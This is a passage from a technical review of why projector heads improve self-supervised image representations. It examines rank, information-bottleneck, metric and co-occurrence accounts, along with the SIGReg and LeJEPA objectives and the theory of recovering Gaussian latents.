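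They tested these predictions by training a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits pasted onto them, then measuring how well a linear classifier could recognise the digits. In each positive pair, one view kept its digit and the other lost it with a set probability. The more often the digit disappeared, the greater the representation's advantage over the embedding. When the digit always stayed, making it fainter or clearer hardly affected the representation, but the embedding did best when the digit was moderately visible. When one view always lost its digit, stronger weight decay reduced the representation's advantage and eventually reversed it.

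A fixed projector can produce the same effect by weighting coordinates unequally. Xue and colleagues replaced the learned projector with one that divides the i-th coordinate by κⁱ⁻¹, where κ is slightly above 1. The digit experiment used κ = 1.05, which gives the 96th of 512 coordinates about 1% of the first one's weight, so this projector is a gradual version of DirectCLR's slice. Digit accuracy was 97.3% with either projector and 77.0% without one. The fixed projector did worse than the learned one in a supervised experiment, in which a network learned CIFAR-100's broad categories and was then tested on its 100 narrower classes. Accuracy was 21.8% without a projector, 30.2% with the fixed one and 36.0% with the learned one.

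### Why depth and nonlinearity matter

Nonlinear projectors do better than linear ones, and each layer that Mialon and colleagues added to VICReg's projector raised accuracy further. Distance from the loss therefore can't be the only thing that counts, because if it were, one extra layer of any kind would be enough.

Xue and colleagues' linear model partly explains the effect of depth. In a network with L layers, layer l gives a feature the weight c^(l/L), where c is the feature's weight in the final output. Suppose the backbone is a single layer and c = 0.01. The feature's weight in the representation is then 0.01 without a projector, and 0.10, 0.22 and 0.32 with projectors of one, two and three layers. Each added layer multiplies the weight by a smaller factor than the one before, much as the gains with VICReg became smaller.

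The same formula predicts that a projector barely helps a deep backbone. With 50 backbone layers, a three-layer projector would raise the feature's weight only from 0.01 to 0.013. The linear model can therefore explain the size of the projector's effect in a ResNet-50 only if that network behaves like a much shallower one. Its residual connections might make it behave that way.

The model also doesn't imply that the layer just before the projector is always best. In a simulated 12-layer network, the layer needing the fewest labels was in the middle for some tasks. It moved further down as the loss gave less weight to the feature the task required.

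Nonlinearity also lets the projector remove a feature from the embedding while the backbone keeps it. Xue and colleagues proved this only for a network that never mixes features. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain how nonlinear projectors prevent collapse.

### Low rank as a cause or a symptom

DirectCLR keeps the representation's rank up without a separate projector, so its accuracy gives some idea of how much rank matters. The last column of the table shows how much of the accuracy gap between no projector and a nonlinear projector DirectCLR closed in each test.

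| Experiment | No projector | DirectCLR | Nonlinear projector | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, ImageNet, linear probe | 51.5% | 62.7% | 66.5% | 75% |
| Gupta and colleagues, TinyImageNet, linear probe | 35.0% | 46.7% | 50.6% | 75% |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-100, linear probe | 54.8% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 79% |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 47.7% | 52.2% | 56.1% | 54% |
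| Manna and colleagues, CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 52.8% | 53.2% | 56.3% | 11% |

The type of classifier accounts for some of the variation. The backbone may matter too, because Manna and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the other experiments used a ResNet-50. DirectCLR did not match a nonlinear projector in any of these tests.

Besides changing the rank, DirectCLR exempts most directions of the representation from the loss, so the representation may keep features that the loss would otherwise suppress. The last-layer penalty is a cleaner test of rank because the loss still applies to the whole representation. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the penalty recovered much less of the gap than DirectCLR did.

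Manna and colleagues also lowered the rank on purpose by holding some of the representation's 512 coordinates at zero while training without a projector. With 32 coordinates at zero, accuracy hardly changed (84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100). With 312 at zero, the rank could be at most 200, and accuracy was 83.2% and 49.4%, 1.3 and 3.4 points below the unrestricted model. Limiting the rank thus does some harm, but the model kept most of its accuracy without three-fifths of the dimensions.

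In Xue and colleagues' model, low effective rank is mainly a symptom of the loss giving little weight to features that augmentation disturbs. That low weight also makes tasks that depend on those features harder. Evening out the variances could help a probe trained on few labels but can't restore a feature the network has dropped.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues raised rank with almost no change in accuracy, though on graphs instead of images. They added the WERank penalty to a version of BYOL that learns features for the nodes of a graph. On two datasets, the penalty brought both the representation and the embedding to full rank. Accuracy went from 68.98% to 69.07% on a dataset of protein interactions, and from 71.74% to 71.62% on a citation network of computer science papers. The protein result is weak evidence about rank, because an untrained network with random weights reached 77.7%. The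 researchers suggest that a low-dimensional output may be enough for both datasets, because each node has only 50 or 128 input features.

The penalty did help on the citation network when augmentation was very weak. With augmentation at a twentieth of its usual strength, the penalty raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.0%, but at half the usual strength the gain had disappeared. In simulations, the penalty prevented the collapse that comes from stacking linear layers, but there too it worked less well as stronger augmentation left the two views with less information in common.

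## Whether the projector removes information that the backbone keeps

Raising the representation's rank recovers only part of a projector's benefit, so researchers have also compared the information in the two layers. The layers nearest the loss may remove information that later tasks need. If so, discarding them leaves a layer that still has that information. This could explain why r is better than u within a single run, but only if something stops the backbone from removing the same information.

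### Choosing where to cut

*Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) treats discarding the projector as one case of a more general method. Researchers train a network on one task, remove the layers above some point, freeze the rest and fit a small new classifier for a second task. Transfer learning researchers had used intermediate layers like this for years. Adding a projector changes how the network trains, but the cut only changes which layer people use afterwards, so the best place to cut need not be the boundary between backbone and projector.

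To vary the mismatch between the two tasks, they rendered 3D objects with known rotation, floor colour and lighting, and trained a supervised network to predict the rotation. Linear regression predicted rotation best from the network's last layer, but predicted other properties, such as the spotlight's angle, best from a layer three to five steps earlier. With SimCLR, the backbone's last block was best for predicting rotation, and the block before it was best for the spotlight's colour. So for some tasks, it works better to discard the backbone's last block along with the projector.

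Supervised networks behaved similarly on photographs. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a three-layer projector on 250 of ImageNet's classes. On new photographs of those classes, all layers gave similar accuracy, with the projector slightly ahead. On groups of classes the network had never seen, accuracy differed widely between layers, and an earlier layer was always best. Removing too many layers can also reduce accuracy. When they tested a supervised model on artificially distorted photographs, the average error was 59.0% at the projector's last layer, 58.0% at its first and 63.3% at the backbone. With SimCLR, the backbone was best for ImageNet, but the projector's first layer was best for satellite images and for ImageNet with only 1% of the labels.

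In their most direct test, Bordes and colleagues changed the positive pairs. Besides a standard SimCLR model, they trained one that paired images with their nearest neighbours, as found by an earlier self-supervised model, and one that paired images of the same class. Pairing by nearest neighbour reduced the representation's advantage over the embedding on several datasets, and pairing by class reversed it on ImageNet. Class labels also give the network information that standard training lacks, but the nearest-neighbour pairs moved the results in the same direction without using labels.

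They then trained a generative model to produce images from each layer's output. When the network was trained on standard positive pairs and given a photo of a golden retriever, the images generated from the projector's last layers showed dogs of other breeds, while those generated from the representation showed golden retrievers. When it was trained on pairs of images with the same class label, the images generated from every layer showed the correct breed.

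These results show that the mismatch between tasks predicts when removing the projector helps, but not why the backbone still contains the breed. A loss that rewards ignoring the breed could have removed it from the backbone too. Still, the backbone seems partly insulated from the loss. When Bordes and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature or BYOL's learning rate, probe accuracy changed a lot on the projector's output but stayed almost constant on the backbone's.

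### The information-bottleneck account

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, describe the difference between the layers with information theory. The entropy H(a) measures how much information it takes to specify a, and the mutual information I(a; b) measures how much a reveals about b. They model training as the chain

Y → x → r → u → T

where Y is the label in a later task and T is the self-supervised target, which specifies which views belong together. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the variable just before it. From this they derive a lower and an upper bound on what the representation reveals about the label:

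I(r; Y) ≥ I(r; T) − I(r; u) + I(T; Y)

I(r; Y) ≤ I(u; Y) − I(r; u) + H(r)

The term I(r; u) has a minus sign in both, so they conclude that a good projector passes on as little of the representation as it can while keeping the information needed for the loss. Without a projector, u equals r and I(r; u) is as large as possible, which they say is why such models perform poorly.

The lower bound can't support this conclusion. In the chain, r affects T only through u, so r carries no more information about T than about u. The first two terms therefore sum to at most zero, and the bound never exceeds I(T; Y). The chain alone already implies I(r; Y) ≥ I(T; Y) for any projector, so reducing I(r; u) can at best raise the new bound to this simpler one. A low bound also doesn't mean that the representation is poor.

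Suppose there are four equally common images: a red car, a blue car, a red bird and a blue bird. The target depends only on the object, the projector passes on only the object, and the later task is to predict the colour. If the backbone keeps both properties, its output carries one bit of information about the colour. The lower bound is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits and the upper bound is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 bit. If the backbone drops the colour, its output carries no information about it, but the lower bound is still 0. The upper bound falls to 0 only because it includes H(r), which already depends on what the backbone kept.

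The chain is also a doubtful model of training because it implies that a representation can't contain information about the pairing of views that the embedding lacks. A representation can contain such information, since the pairing comes from the data and the network doesn't compute it from the embedding.

### Estimating and limiting the information

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so Ouyang and colleagues use a substitute. For n images, they build the matrix A of cosine similarities between the representations and the matrix B of those between the embeddings, then compute

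H(A) = −log tr((A/n)²) and I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A ∘ B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and A ∘ B multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If all n outputs point in the same direction, H(A) is 0, and if they are all perpendicular, it is log n.

This entropy is closely related to effective rank. The eigenvalues of A/n sum to 1, so the exponential of H(A) is their participation ratio. The non-zero ones are also the non-zero eigenvalues of the average of r rᵀ for representations scaled to length 1. Apart from this scaling and the missing subtraction of the mean, H(A) is therefore the logarithm of the effective rank. Experiments that use it in place of entropy can't cleanly separate explanations in terms of information from those in terms of rank.

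The estimate of I(r; T) is the negative of the contrastive loss computed on the representation. This leaves out a constant, so the estimates are negative, although true mutual information never is. Across 16 combinations of projector and training settings on each CIFAR dataset, both estimated bounds rose with probe accuracy. In three groups of six models with nearly equal estimates of I(r; T), accuracy rose as the estimate of I(r; u) fell. The estimates may therefore be useful for comparing projectors, even though the bounds don't justify them.

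Ouyang and colleagues also changed the projector in three ways. They added the estimate of I(r; u) to the loss as a penalty. In a rounded projector, they restricted each embedding coordinate to 30 values for SimCLR and 3 for Barlow Twins. In a sparse projector, they kept only the most active hidden units for each image and set the others to zero. The table gives the representation's probe accuracy with a ResNet-18 backbone.

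| Dataset | Method | Standard | Penalty | Rounded | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Barlow Twins | 64.2% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 67.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Barlow Twins | 70.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.9% |

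Every change improved accuracy, by 0.26 to 3.99 points. As each restriction got stronger, accuracy first rose and then fell. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, the estimate of I(r; u) for SimCLR on CIFAR-100 dropped from 1.28 to 0.36, but accuracy fell from 59.4% to 50.7%. The estimate of I(r; T) also fell, so the projector was losing information needed for the training task as well.

The sparse projector produced the largest gains, but it also differed from the standard one in size. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, it had 100,000 hidden units, with 100 active at a time, while the standard projector had 2,048. Mialon and colleagues had already found that width alone improves VICReg. The paper reports no variation between runs, so the gains of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 may be noise. Some of the benefit also comes from making the representation easier for a linear probe to read. With nonlinear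 classifiers on CIFAR-100, the gain from the penalty fell from 1.3 to 0.6 points and the gain from rounding fell from 2.0 to 1.0.

### The projector as a learned metric

Chaudhry asks how a projector changes the loss that the backbone experiences. If the representation moves by a small step v, the embedding moves by about Jv, where J is the matrix of the projector's derivatives at r. The squared length of that movement is

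vᵀJᵀJv

so the matrix JᵀJ acts as a metric, a rule for measuring distance between nearby representations. The loss notices a change in r only as far as this metric gives it length. A linear projector uses the same metric everywhere. A nonlinear one can stretch a direction for representations of cars and shrink the same direction for representations of birds.

The projector also affects how the loss curves. Let H_u be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding, and g its gradient there. By the chain rule, the second derivatives with respect to the representation are

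H_r = Jᵀ H_u J + Σᵢ gᵢ ∇²pᵢ(r)

where pᵢ is the projector's i-th output. The first part is the loss's own curvature, pulled back through the projector. The sum comes from the curvature of the projector itself and is zero if the projector is linear.

The pulled-back term affects the speed of training. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as strongly along one direction of the embedding as along another. Gradient descent must then take steps small enough for the sharply curved direction, which makes progress slow along the other. A linear projector that shrinks the sharply curved direction tenfold divides its curvature by 100, so training can progress equally fast along both. Chaudhry proves that a linear projector can equalise the curvature in this way around any one point, for as many directions as the loss curves in. He calls this whitening, which usually means equalising variances. His theorem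 concerns curvature instead, so it doesn't imply that the representation will have high rank.

A nonlinear projector's metric can vary from point to point. Chaudhry proves that, for any smooth training path with a constant number of curved directions, some multi-layer projector makes the pulled-back curvature almost equal in all of those directions at every point. The proof constructs an ideal map and then uses the fact that neural networks can approximate smooth maps and their derivatives. It doesn't show that training finds such a projector, and Chaudhry leaves the training dynamics as an open question. The theorem also assumes a fixed path, although changing the projector would change the backbone's path, and it ignores the projector's own curvature.

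His experiments don't confirm the whitening either. He tracked the ratio of the representation's largest variance to its smallest while training with a smooth projector. The ratio jumped early and then levelled off, and he interprets the resulting inequality between the variances as a sign of a healthy projector.

### Directions that augmentation changes

Rotating a photograph by a small angle moves its representation along some direction v. If the embedding doesn't change, then Jv = 0, where J is the projector's Jacobian, so v has zero length under the projector's metric. Chaudhry proves this for continuous augmentations, such as changes in rotation or brightness, but not for discrete ones, such as flips.

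He then uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely one could estimate the rotation angle from a slightly noisy output. If the projector has become fully invariant, the embedding's Fisher information has lower rank than the representation's, by the number of independent augmentation directions. The proof assumes that the representation still responds to the augmentation. But Jv is also zero when v is zero, as it is if the backbone itself has become invariant. Chaudhry justifies the assumption by the backbone's random initial weights and high capacity, but neither determines what the backbone has learned by the end of training. The theorem therefore describes how the two layers differ if the backbone keeps the information, but does not show that it does.

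To measure the difference, he trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and included rotation among the augmentations. He then computed the representation and the embedding of 15 images at 12 angles around the full circle. For a given image, the mean squared distance of the outputs from their centre was about 22 times smaller in the embedding than in the representation. A linear probe identified the angle with 52.3% accuracy from the representation and 37.6% from the embedding. A nonlinear probe reached 55.5% and 43.6%, respectively.

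Most of that compression also applied to differences between classes. The distance between rotated copies of an image shrank by a factor of 4.8, and the distance between class centres shrank by a factor of 3.9. The ratio of class distance to rotation distance therefore rose by a factor of only 1.2, which is within the variation between images. The result was similar but more extreme in a small vision transformer, whose projector shrank rotation distances by a factor of 64 and class distances by a factor of 56.

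Deeper projectors widened the gap between the layers. The table gives Chaudhry's results with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where compression is the reduction in mean squared spread.

| Projector | Probe accuracy, representation | Probe accuracy, embedding | Compression of rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.1% | 64.2% | 49 times |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% | 57 times |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% | 79 times |

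The representation improved as the embedding got worse. This fits the idea that deeper projectors handle more of what the loss requires, and it agrees with the gains Mialon and colleagues found when they added layers to VICReg's projector.

This account doesn't fit all public models trained on ImageNet. In DINO's vision transformer, Chaudhry found that the projector reduced the spread of rotated copies by a factor of more than 1,000, though he measured raw outputs, so some of this may reflect a smaller overall scale. VICReg's projector hardly reduced the spread (from 4.71 to 4.60 for rotation), and it increased the spread for changes in saturation and blur. The cosine similarity between the augmented copies and the original, which doesn't depend on scale, also fell. Barlow Twins behaved much like VICReg. Chaudhry suggests that these projectors spread the outputs to satisfy the penalty on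 correlated coordinates. But VICReg's representation still performs much better than its embedding, so compression of augmented copies can't be the general reason why r is better than u.

### Escaping from a collapsed state

The rest of Chaudhry's theory uses the projector's own curvature. Suppose the representation is a single number r, the projector computes u = r² and the loss is (u − 1)². At r = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to r is zero. The loss's curvature there is the sum of the pulled-back term, 2 × 0² = 0, and a term from the projector's curvature, −2 × 2 = −4. The sum is negative, so a small step in either direction lowers the loss. With a linear projector u = wr, the loss's curvature with respect to r would be 2w², which is never negative.

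The sign of the curvature depends on the projector. With u = −r², the curvature at zero would be +4 and the network would be stuck there. Chaudhry argues that a randomly initialised projector with many inputs curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so there is almost always a direction of escape. In one remark, he claims that the exceptions have zero probability, but he proves only the weaker result that their share of all possible settings shrinks as the representation gets more dimensions.

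In the trapped state that Chaudhry's theorem describes, the backbone gives every image nearly the same output. This is complete collapse, although he calls it dimensional collapse. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SimCLR's embedding loses only some of its dimensions. It also requires the gradient g to be non-zero in the collapsed state, which Chaudhry expects to hold for methods such as BYOL and SimSiam because their two branches differ.

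The proof also needs smooth activation functions, but most projectors use ReLUs. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at its kink, so a ReLU projector has no curvature term. Chaudhry argues that these projectors escape collapse because training steps have a finite size and because BatchNorm rescales each coordinate across the batch.

He tested this with a SimSiam-style loss on CIFAR-10, starting near collapse and without BatchNorm. With Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, negative curvature appeared just as the representation's variance began to rise. With ReLU, neither happened, but the variance did start to change when he added BatchNorm or used a larger learning rate. Linear projectors have no curvature term, yet they also eventually drifted out of the collapsed state. With a vision transformer, every projector stayed near collapse for all 20 epochs. In these runs,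 negative curvature was neither necessary nor sufficient for escaping collapse.

### Objects that occur together

The projector seems mainly to filter out information, but Aubret and colleagues found that its hidden layers also show which objects tend to appear in the same scene, something the representation shows only weakly. If one crop of a dining table shows a fork and another shows food, the loss pulls their embeddings together. Over many photographs, the network could learn that forks and food tend to appear together.

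To test this, they cut objects out of their backgrounds, so that a fork, for example, appeared without a plate or table. For each layer, they averaged the outputs within each object category, measured the cosine similarity between these averages, and compared the similarities with how often the categories occur together in a separate collection of photographs. One comparison, COCO-THINGS, used 736 object images from 53 categories and co-occurrence counts from the COCO dataset. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100) for public models trained on ImageNet, including the contrastive method MoCo v3.

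| Model | Backbone | Best earlier projector block | Last projector block tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 22.3 | −4.9 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 16.8 | −3.4 |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 6.5 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 9.0 | 33.4 | 13.9 |

The highest-scoring block was always a projector block before the last one. The comparison slightly favours the projector, because each block's score is the best of several steps within it. The projector's advantage was much smaller on a larger comparison with 1,002 categories, where BYOL's backbone scored slightly higher than its projector (39.8 against 39.3). But the projector's nonlinearity matters on COCO-THINGS. When Aubret and colleagues retrained BYOL, its best layer scored 2.3 with a linear projector and 22.5 with a nonlinear one.

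Some projector layers also matched human judgement better than the backbone did. In about 4 million trials, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The correlation with these choices was 18.3 for BYOL's backbone, 22.7 for the first block of its projector and 8.0 for the last. For DINO, the projector was only slightly higher than the backbone, at 31.1 compared with 30.5.

The projector's only input is r, so it can't add information about the image. It can rearrange the information in r so that a fork lies closer to food than to a surfboard. Discarding details that distinguish a fork from food would help with this. As related objects became more similar, their categories became harder to tell apart. BYOL's accuracy at matching single images of the same category fell from 89.9% at the backbone to 83.1% and then 71.7% in the projector.

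To find out whether learning such relations helps the backbone, Aubret and colleagues randomly sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 300 groups and sometimes paired photographs of different classes from the same group. When they did this for 30% of pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by up to 5.5 points, but it fell with higher shares. They conclude that object co-occurrence can drive the learning of categories. But they built the groups from class labels, with only about three classes in each, so the pairs also carried a good deal of information about the labels, which may explain some of the gain.

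### Why the backbone keeps what the loss does not reward

If the projector ignores colour, the loss is the same whether the backbone keeps or drops the colour of a cat's coat. The loss also no longer trains the backbone to remove colour once the projector ignores it, so the backbone would keep the information if the projector became invariant first. Chaudhry assumes that projectors adapt faster, and his measurements partly support this. Without BatchNorm, updates relative to weight size were about 90 times as large in a Swish projector as in the backbone, but with BatchNorm they were only 0.9 times as large. Projectors with BatchNorm are common, and their backbones keep the information too, so faster learning can't be the whole reason.

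The model in which features fade from layer to layer doesn't require a faster projector, because the embedding can lose a feature first even when the backbone and projector weaken it at the same time. Of the accounts so far, this one most directly addresses whether the projector removes information that the backbone keeps, although its proof covers only a very simple network.

Chaudhry argues that, with a linear projector, weight decay eventually removes every direction of the representation that the projector ignores, which would leave the representation with no more dimensions than the embedding. This did not happen with the linear projectors in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because training stopped long before weight decay had removed those directions.

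Vanishing gradients can explain why a backbone keeps information, but not how it learned to recognise car models or dog breeds. Aubret and colleagues' results suggest a reason. To place a fork's representation near that of food, a network first has to recognise the fork. The loss would then reward the backbone for identifying objects, even if the projector later merges them. This explanation suits features that serve as intermediate steps, such as object categories. It is less convincing for the angle of a spotlight or a digit pasted onto an unrelated photograph, because the network hardly needs these for anything else. Vanishing gradients are the more likely explanation for those features.

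## Training objectives that force the output to use every dimension

If the projector mainly protected the backbone from collapse, a loss that penalises unused dimensions should make it unnecessary. VICReg and Barlow Twins both use such a loss. VICReg penalises coordinates whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, and it also penalises the squared covariances between coordinates. Barlow Twins pushes the cross-correlation matrix between the embeddings of paired views towards the identity. An embedding that meets either method's targets has no constant or duplicate coordinates.

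VICReg and Barlow Twins still need a projector. Mialon and colleagues raised VICReg's accuracy by about 20 points with a three-layer projector, and Manna and colleagues found that Barlow Twins without a projector collapsed even more than SimCLR did. Researchers therefore later tried a stricter constraint on the embedding.

### What the covariance leaves open

Two very different distributions can have the same covariance matrix. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding follows a standard normal distribution, and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability. Every point then lies on one of two diagonal lines. But both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so the effective rank is 2 and VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are at their minimum.

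Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, describe this weakness in terms of entropy. VICReg's variance and covariance terms approximate an upper bound on the embedding's entropy, and raising that bound need not raise the entropy. For the two diagonal lines, the bound is as high as for a two-dimensional Gaussian, but the differential entropy is minus infinity because the points fill no area.

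*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead constrains the whole distribution of embeddings, using a regulariser called SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization) to push it towards an isotropic Gaussian. SIGReg projects every embedding onto randomly drawn unit vectors. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian exactly when their projection onto every unit vector does. In the example, projecting onto one diagonal sends half of the points to zero, so the projection is clearly not normal, even though its variance is still 1.

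To measure the mismatch along a direction, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test:

T(a) = n ∫ |φₐ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, with φₐ(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i t a·uⱼ)

Here n is the batch size, w is a weight that is largest near t = 0, and φₐ is the characteristic function (a kind of Fourier transform) of the projected points. The characteristic function of a standard normal distribution is exp(−t²/2). If every embedding were zero, φₐ(t) would be 1 for all t and the penalty would be large, so complete collapse can't minimise it.

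SIGReg averages T over a set of directions and draws new ones at every training step. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. They also showed that a simpler test, which checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, turns the method into VICReg as the number of directions grows.

LeJEPA combines SIGReg with a term that pulls each view's embedding towards the average embedding of the large crops of the same photograph. The recommended weights are 5% for SIGReg and 95% for the other term. The method needs no negatives, stop-gradient, teacher or predictor.

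### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun chose this target by asking which distribution of features suits a probe best when the later task is unknown. For an ordinary least-squares probe, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to Σ 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. When the eigenvalues have a fixed sum, Σ 1/λᵢ is smallest if they are all equal. For example, eigenvalues of (1, 1) give 2, and (1.9, 0.1) give about 10.5.

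However, noisy weights don't necessarily make the predictions noisy, because the noise is largest along directions in which the features hardly vary. Averaged over inputs like the training data, the variance of the predictions is the same for both sets of eigenvalues. Results for other probes support isotropy better. Balestriero and LeCun proved that with a penalty on the weights, unequal eigenvalues increase the bias on at least one task. For nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, they derived expressions for the bias that only the isotropic Gaussian minimises at a fixed total variance.

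The conclusion also depends on treating every direction as equally likely to matter. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (Jenkinson Alvarez, 2026) shows that when the structure of the tasks is known, the best covariance matrix is generally not isotropic. For any fixed shape of the covariance matrix in d dimensions, some task structure makes the worst-case task variance almost d times the best possible value. This result applies to variance, not classification error.

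Jenkinson Alvarez also built a method that prevents collapse without requiring isotropy. It predicts one view from another using equations from mechanics. Its linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 80 epochs was 9.67 points higher than SIGReg's. Control models without key properties of those equations kept the gain, so those properties can't explain it.

### LeJEPA trains through a projector

LeJEPA works well on photographs. A vision transformer with about 300 million weights reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, and a larger one reached 79%. About 50 architectures all scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The training loss also predicts accuracy unusually well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, whereas with SimCLR, settings that improved the training task sometimes lowered probe accuracy.

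These models still have a projector. The theory in *LeJEPA* treats the network as a single function, but its experiments vary the projector's size. The table shows ImageNet probe accuracy for a large vision transformer after 100 epochs, with 1,024 directions in SIGReg.

| Coordinates in the embedding | Representation with 512 coordinates | Representation with 2,048 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 75.29% | 75.32% |
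| 128 | 74.77% | 75.09% |
| 256 | 74.56% | 74.66% |
| 512 | 73.94% | 74.11% |
| 1,024 | 73.65% | 73.94% |

The smallest embedding gave the best accuracy, and did so again with 4,096 directions. The differences are under two points. Every run used a projector, so the comparison doesn't show how much the projector contributes.

In the example code that Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, a small vision transformer outputs a representation of 512 numbers. A three-layer projector expands this to 2,048 and then, in the recommended run, reduces it to 16. Both parts of the loss act on those 16 numbers, but the linear probe takes the 512 as input. The probe reached 90.7% accuracy on Imagenette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet. The implementation by the software company Lightly also puts a projector on the backbone.

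LeJEPA therefore makes the embedding isotropic, although the argument for isotropy concerns the features a probe reads. In the example, SIGReg spreads variance evenly over 16 dimensions but does not directly constrain the 512 dimensions that users keep.

*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2024) describes another method, whose guarantee against collapse relies on the projector. The projector ends in a frozen matrix of random +1s and −1s, whose columns serve as codes. The loss is lower when both views of an image select the same code and when all codes are equally common. Sansone and colleagues proved that, if the backbone has unlimited capacity and the codes are perpendicular, each embedding lines up with one code, apart from a remainder that vanishes as the number of codes grows. The embeddings then form clusters and have uncorrelated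 coordinates. Like SIGReg, this method constrains a layer inside the projector and leaves the representation unconstrained.

### Recovering Gaussian latents

SIGReg determines the distribution of the embeddings, but not which image gets which embedding. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in one idealised setting, pulling partners together settles this too. Their data model has N independent latent factors, each with a standard normal distribution. The partner of z has the latent vector

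z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ξ

where ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation of each factor between the two views. A generator turns z and z′ into images. Write u(z) for the resulting embedding, which also has N coordinates. The network minimises E‖u(z′) − u(z)‖² under the condition that u(z) follows a standard Gaussian. Since every coordinate then has variance 1, this loss equals

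2N − 2 Σᵢ E[uᵢ(z) uᵢ(z′)]

The best embedding is therefore the one whose coordinates correlate most strongly between views.

If a coordinate simply copies a latent factor, its correlation is ρ. Now suppose that it outputs q(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 for one factor z, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Given z, the average of z′² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the average of q(z′) is ρ²q(z), and the correlation is only ρ². The pattern continues. A family of polynomials called the Hermite polynomials has correlation ρ³ at degree 3, ρ⁴ at degree 4 and so on, and products of different factors follow the same rule. Any possible output coordinate is a sum of these polynomials. If w₁, w₂, w₃, … are the shares of its variance at each degree, then

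E[uᵢ(z) uᵢ(z′)] = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The two sides are equal only if w₁ = 1, so only linear coordinates are optimal. With ρ = 0.95, a coordinate with 80% of its variance at degree 1 and 20% at degree 2 has a correlation of 0.9405, compared with 0.95 for a linear coordinate, so its loss is higher.

At the minimum, u(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. Because the covariance matrix QQᵀ must be the identity, Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The embedding contains every latent factor in linear form, and all the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix equal 1. Zimmermann and colleagues proved the same kind of guarantee for InfoNCE on a sphere. The proof here uses only the mean and covariance of the embedding, so in this setting VICReg's weaker constraint would be enough.

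### Why the latents must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for data models in which the latent factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the noise added to each factor is independent of the factor's value. In these models, if every optimal output with identity covariance is linear in the latents, the latents must be Gaussian.

The argument looks for the function φ of a single factor that changes most slowly between views. If the changes are small and random, φ satisfies

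φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −μφ

where p is the factor's density and μ is the rate at which φ loses its correlation. For the optimal output to be linear, φ(z) = z − m must solve this equation for some constant m. Then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, which leaves (log p)′ = −μ(z − m). The logarithm of the density is therefore a quadratic function, so the density is Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function still rises or falls steadily with the factor, so the network recovers a stretched version of it.

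In simulations with different latent distributions, linear recovery was indeed best for Gaussian latents. When the latents had heavier tails, SIGReg and InfoNCE performed better than VICReg, which constrains only the covariance.

The guarantee for Gaussian latents also requires the same ρ for every factor, which real augmentations don't provide. Suppose shape has a correlation of 0.95 between views and colour has a correlation of 0.5. The correlations for the output (shape, colour) add up to 1.45. The output (shape, q(shape)) has the same covariance matrix, but its correlations add up to 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85. A loss that constrains only the covariance would therefore be lower for the second output, which uses both dimensions but contains no information about colour. SIGReg would penalise this output because its points lie on a parabola, but the theorem doesn't establish what a network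 would learn instead.

### How the guarantee weakens

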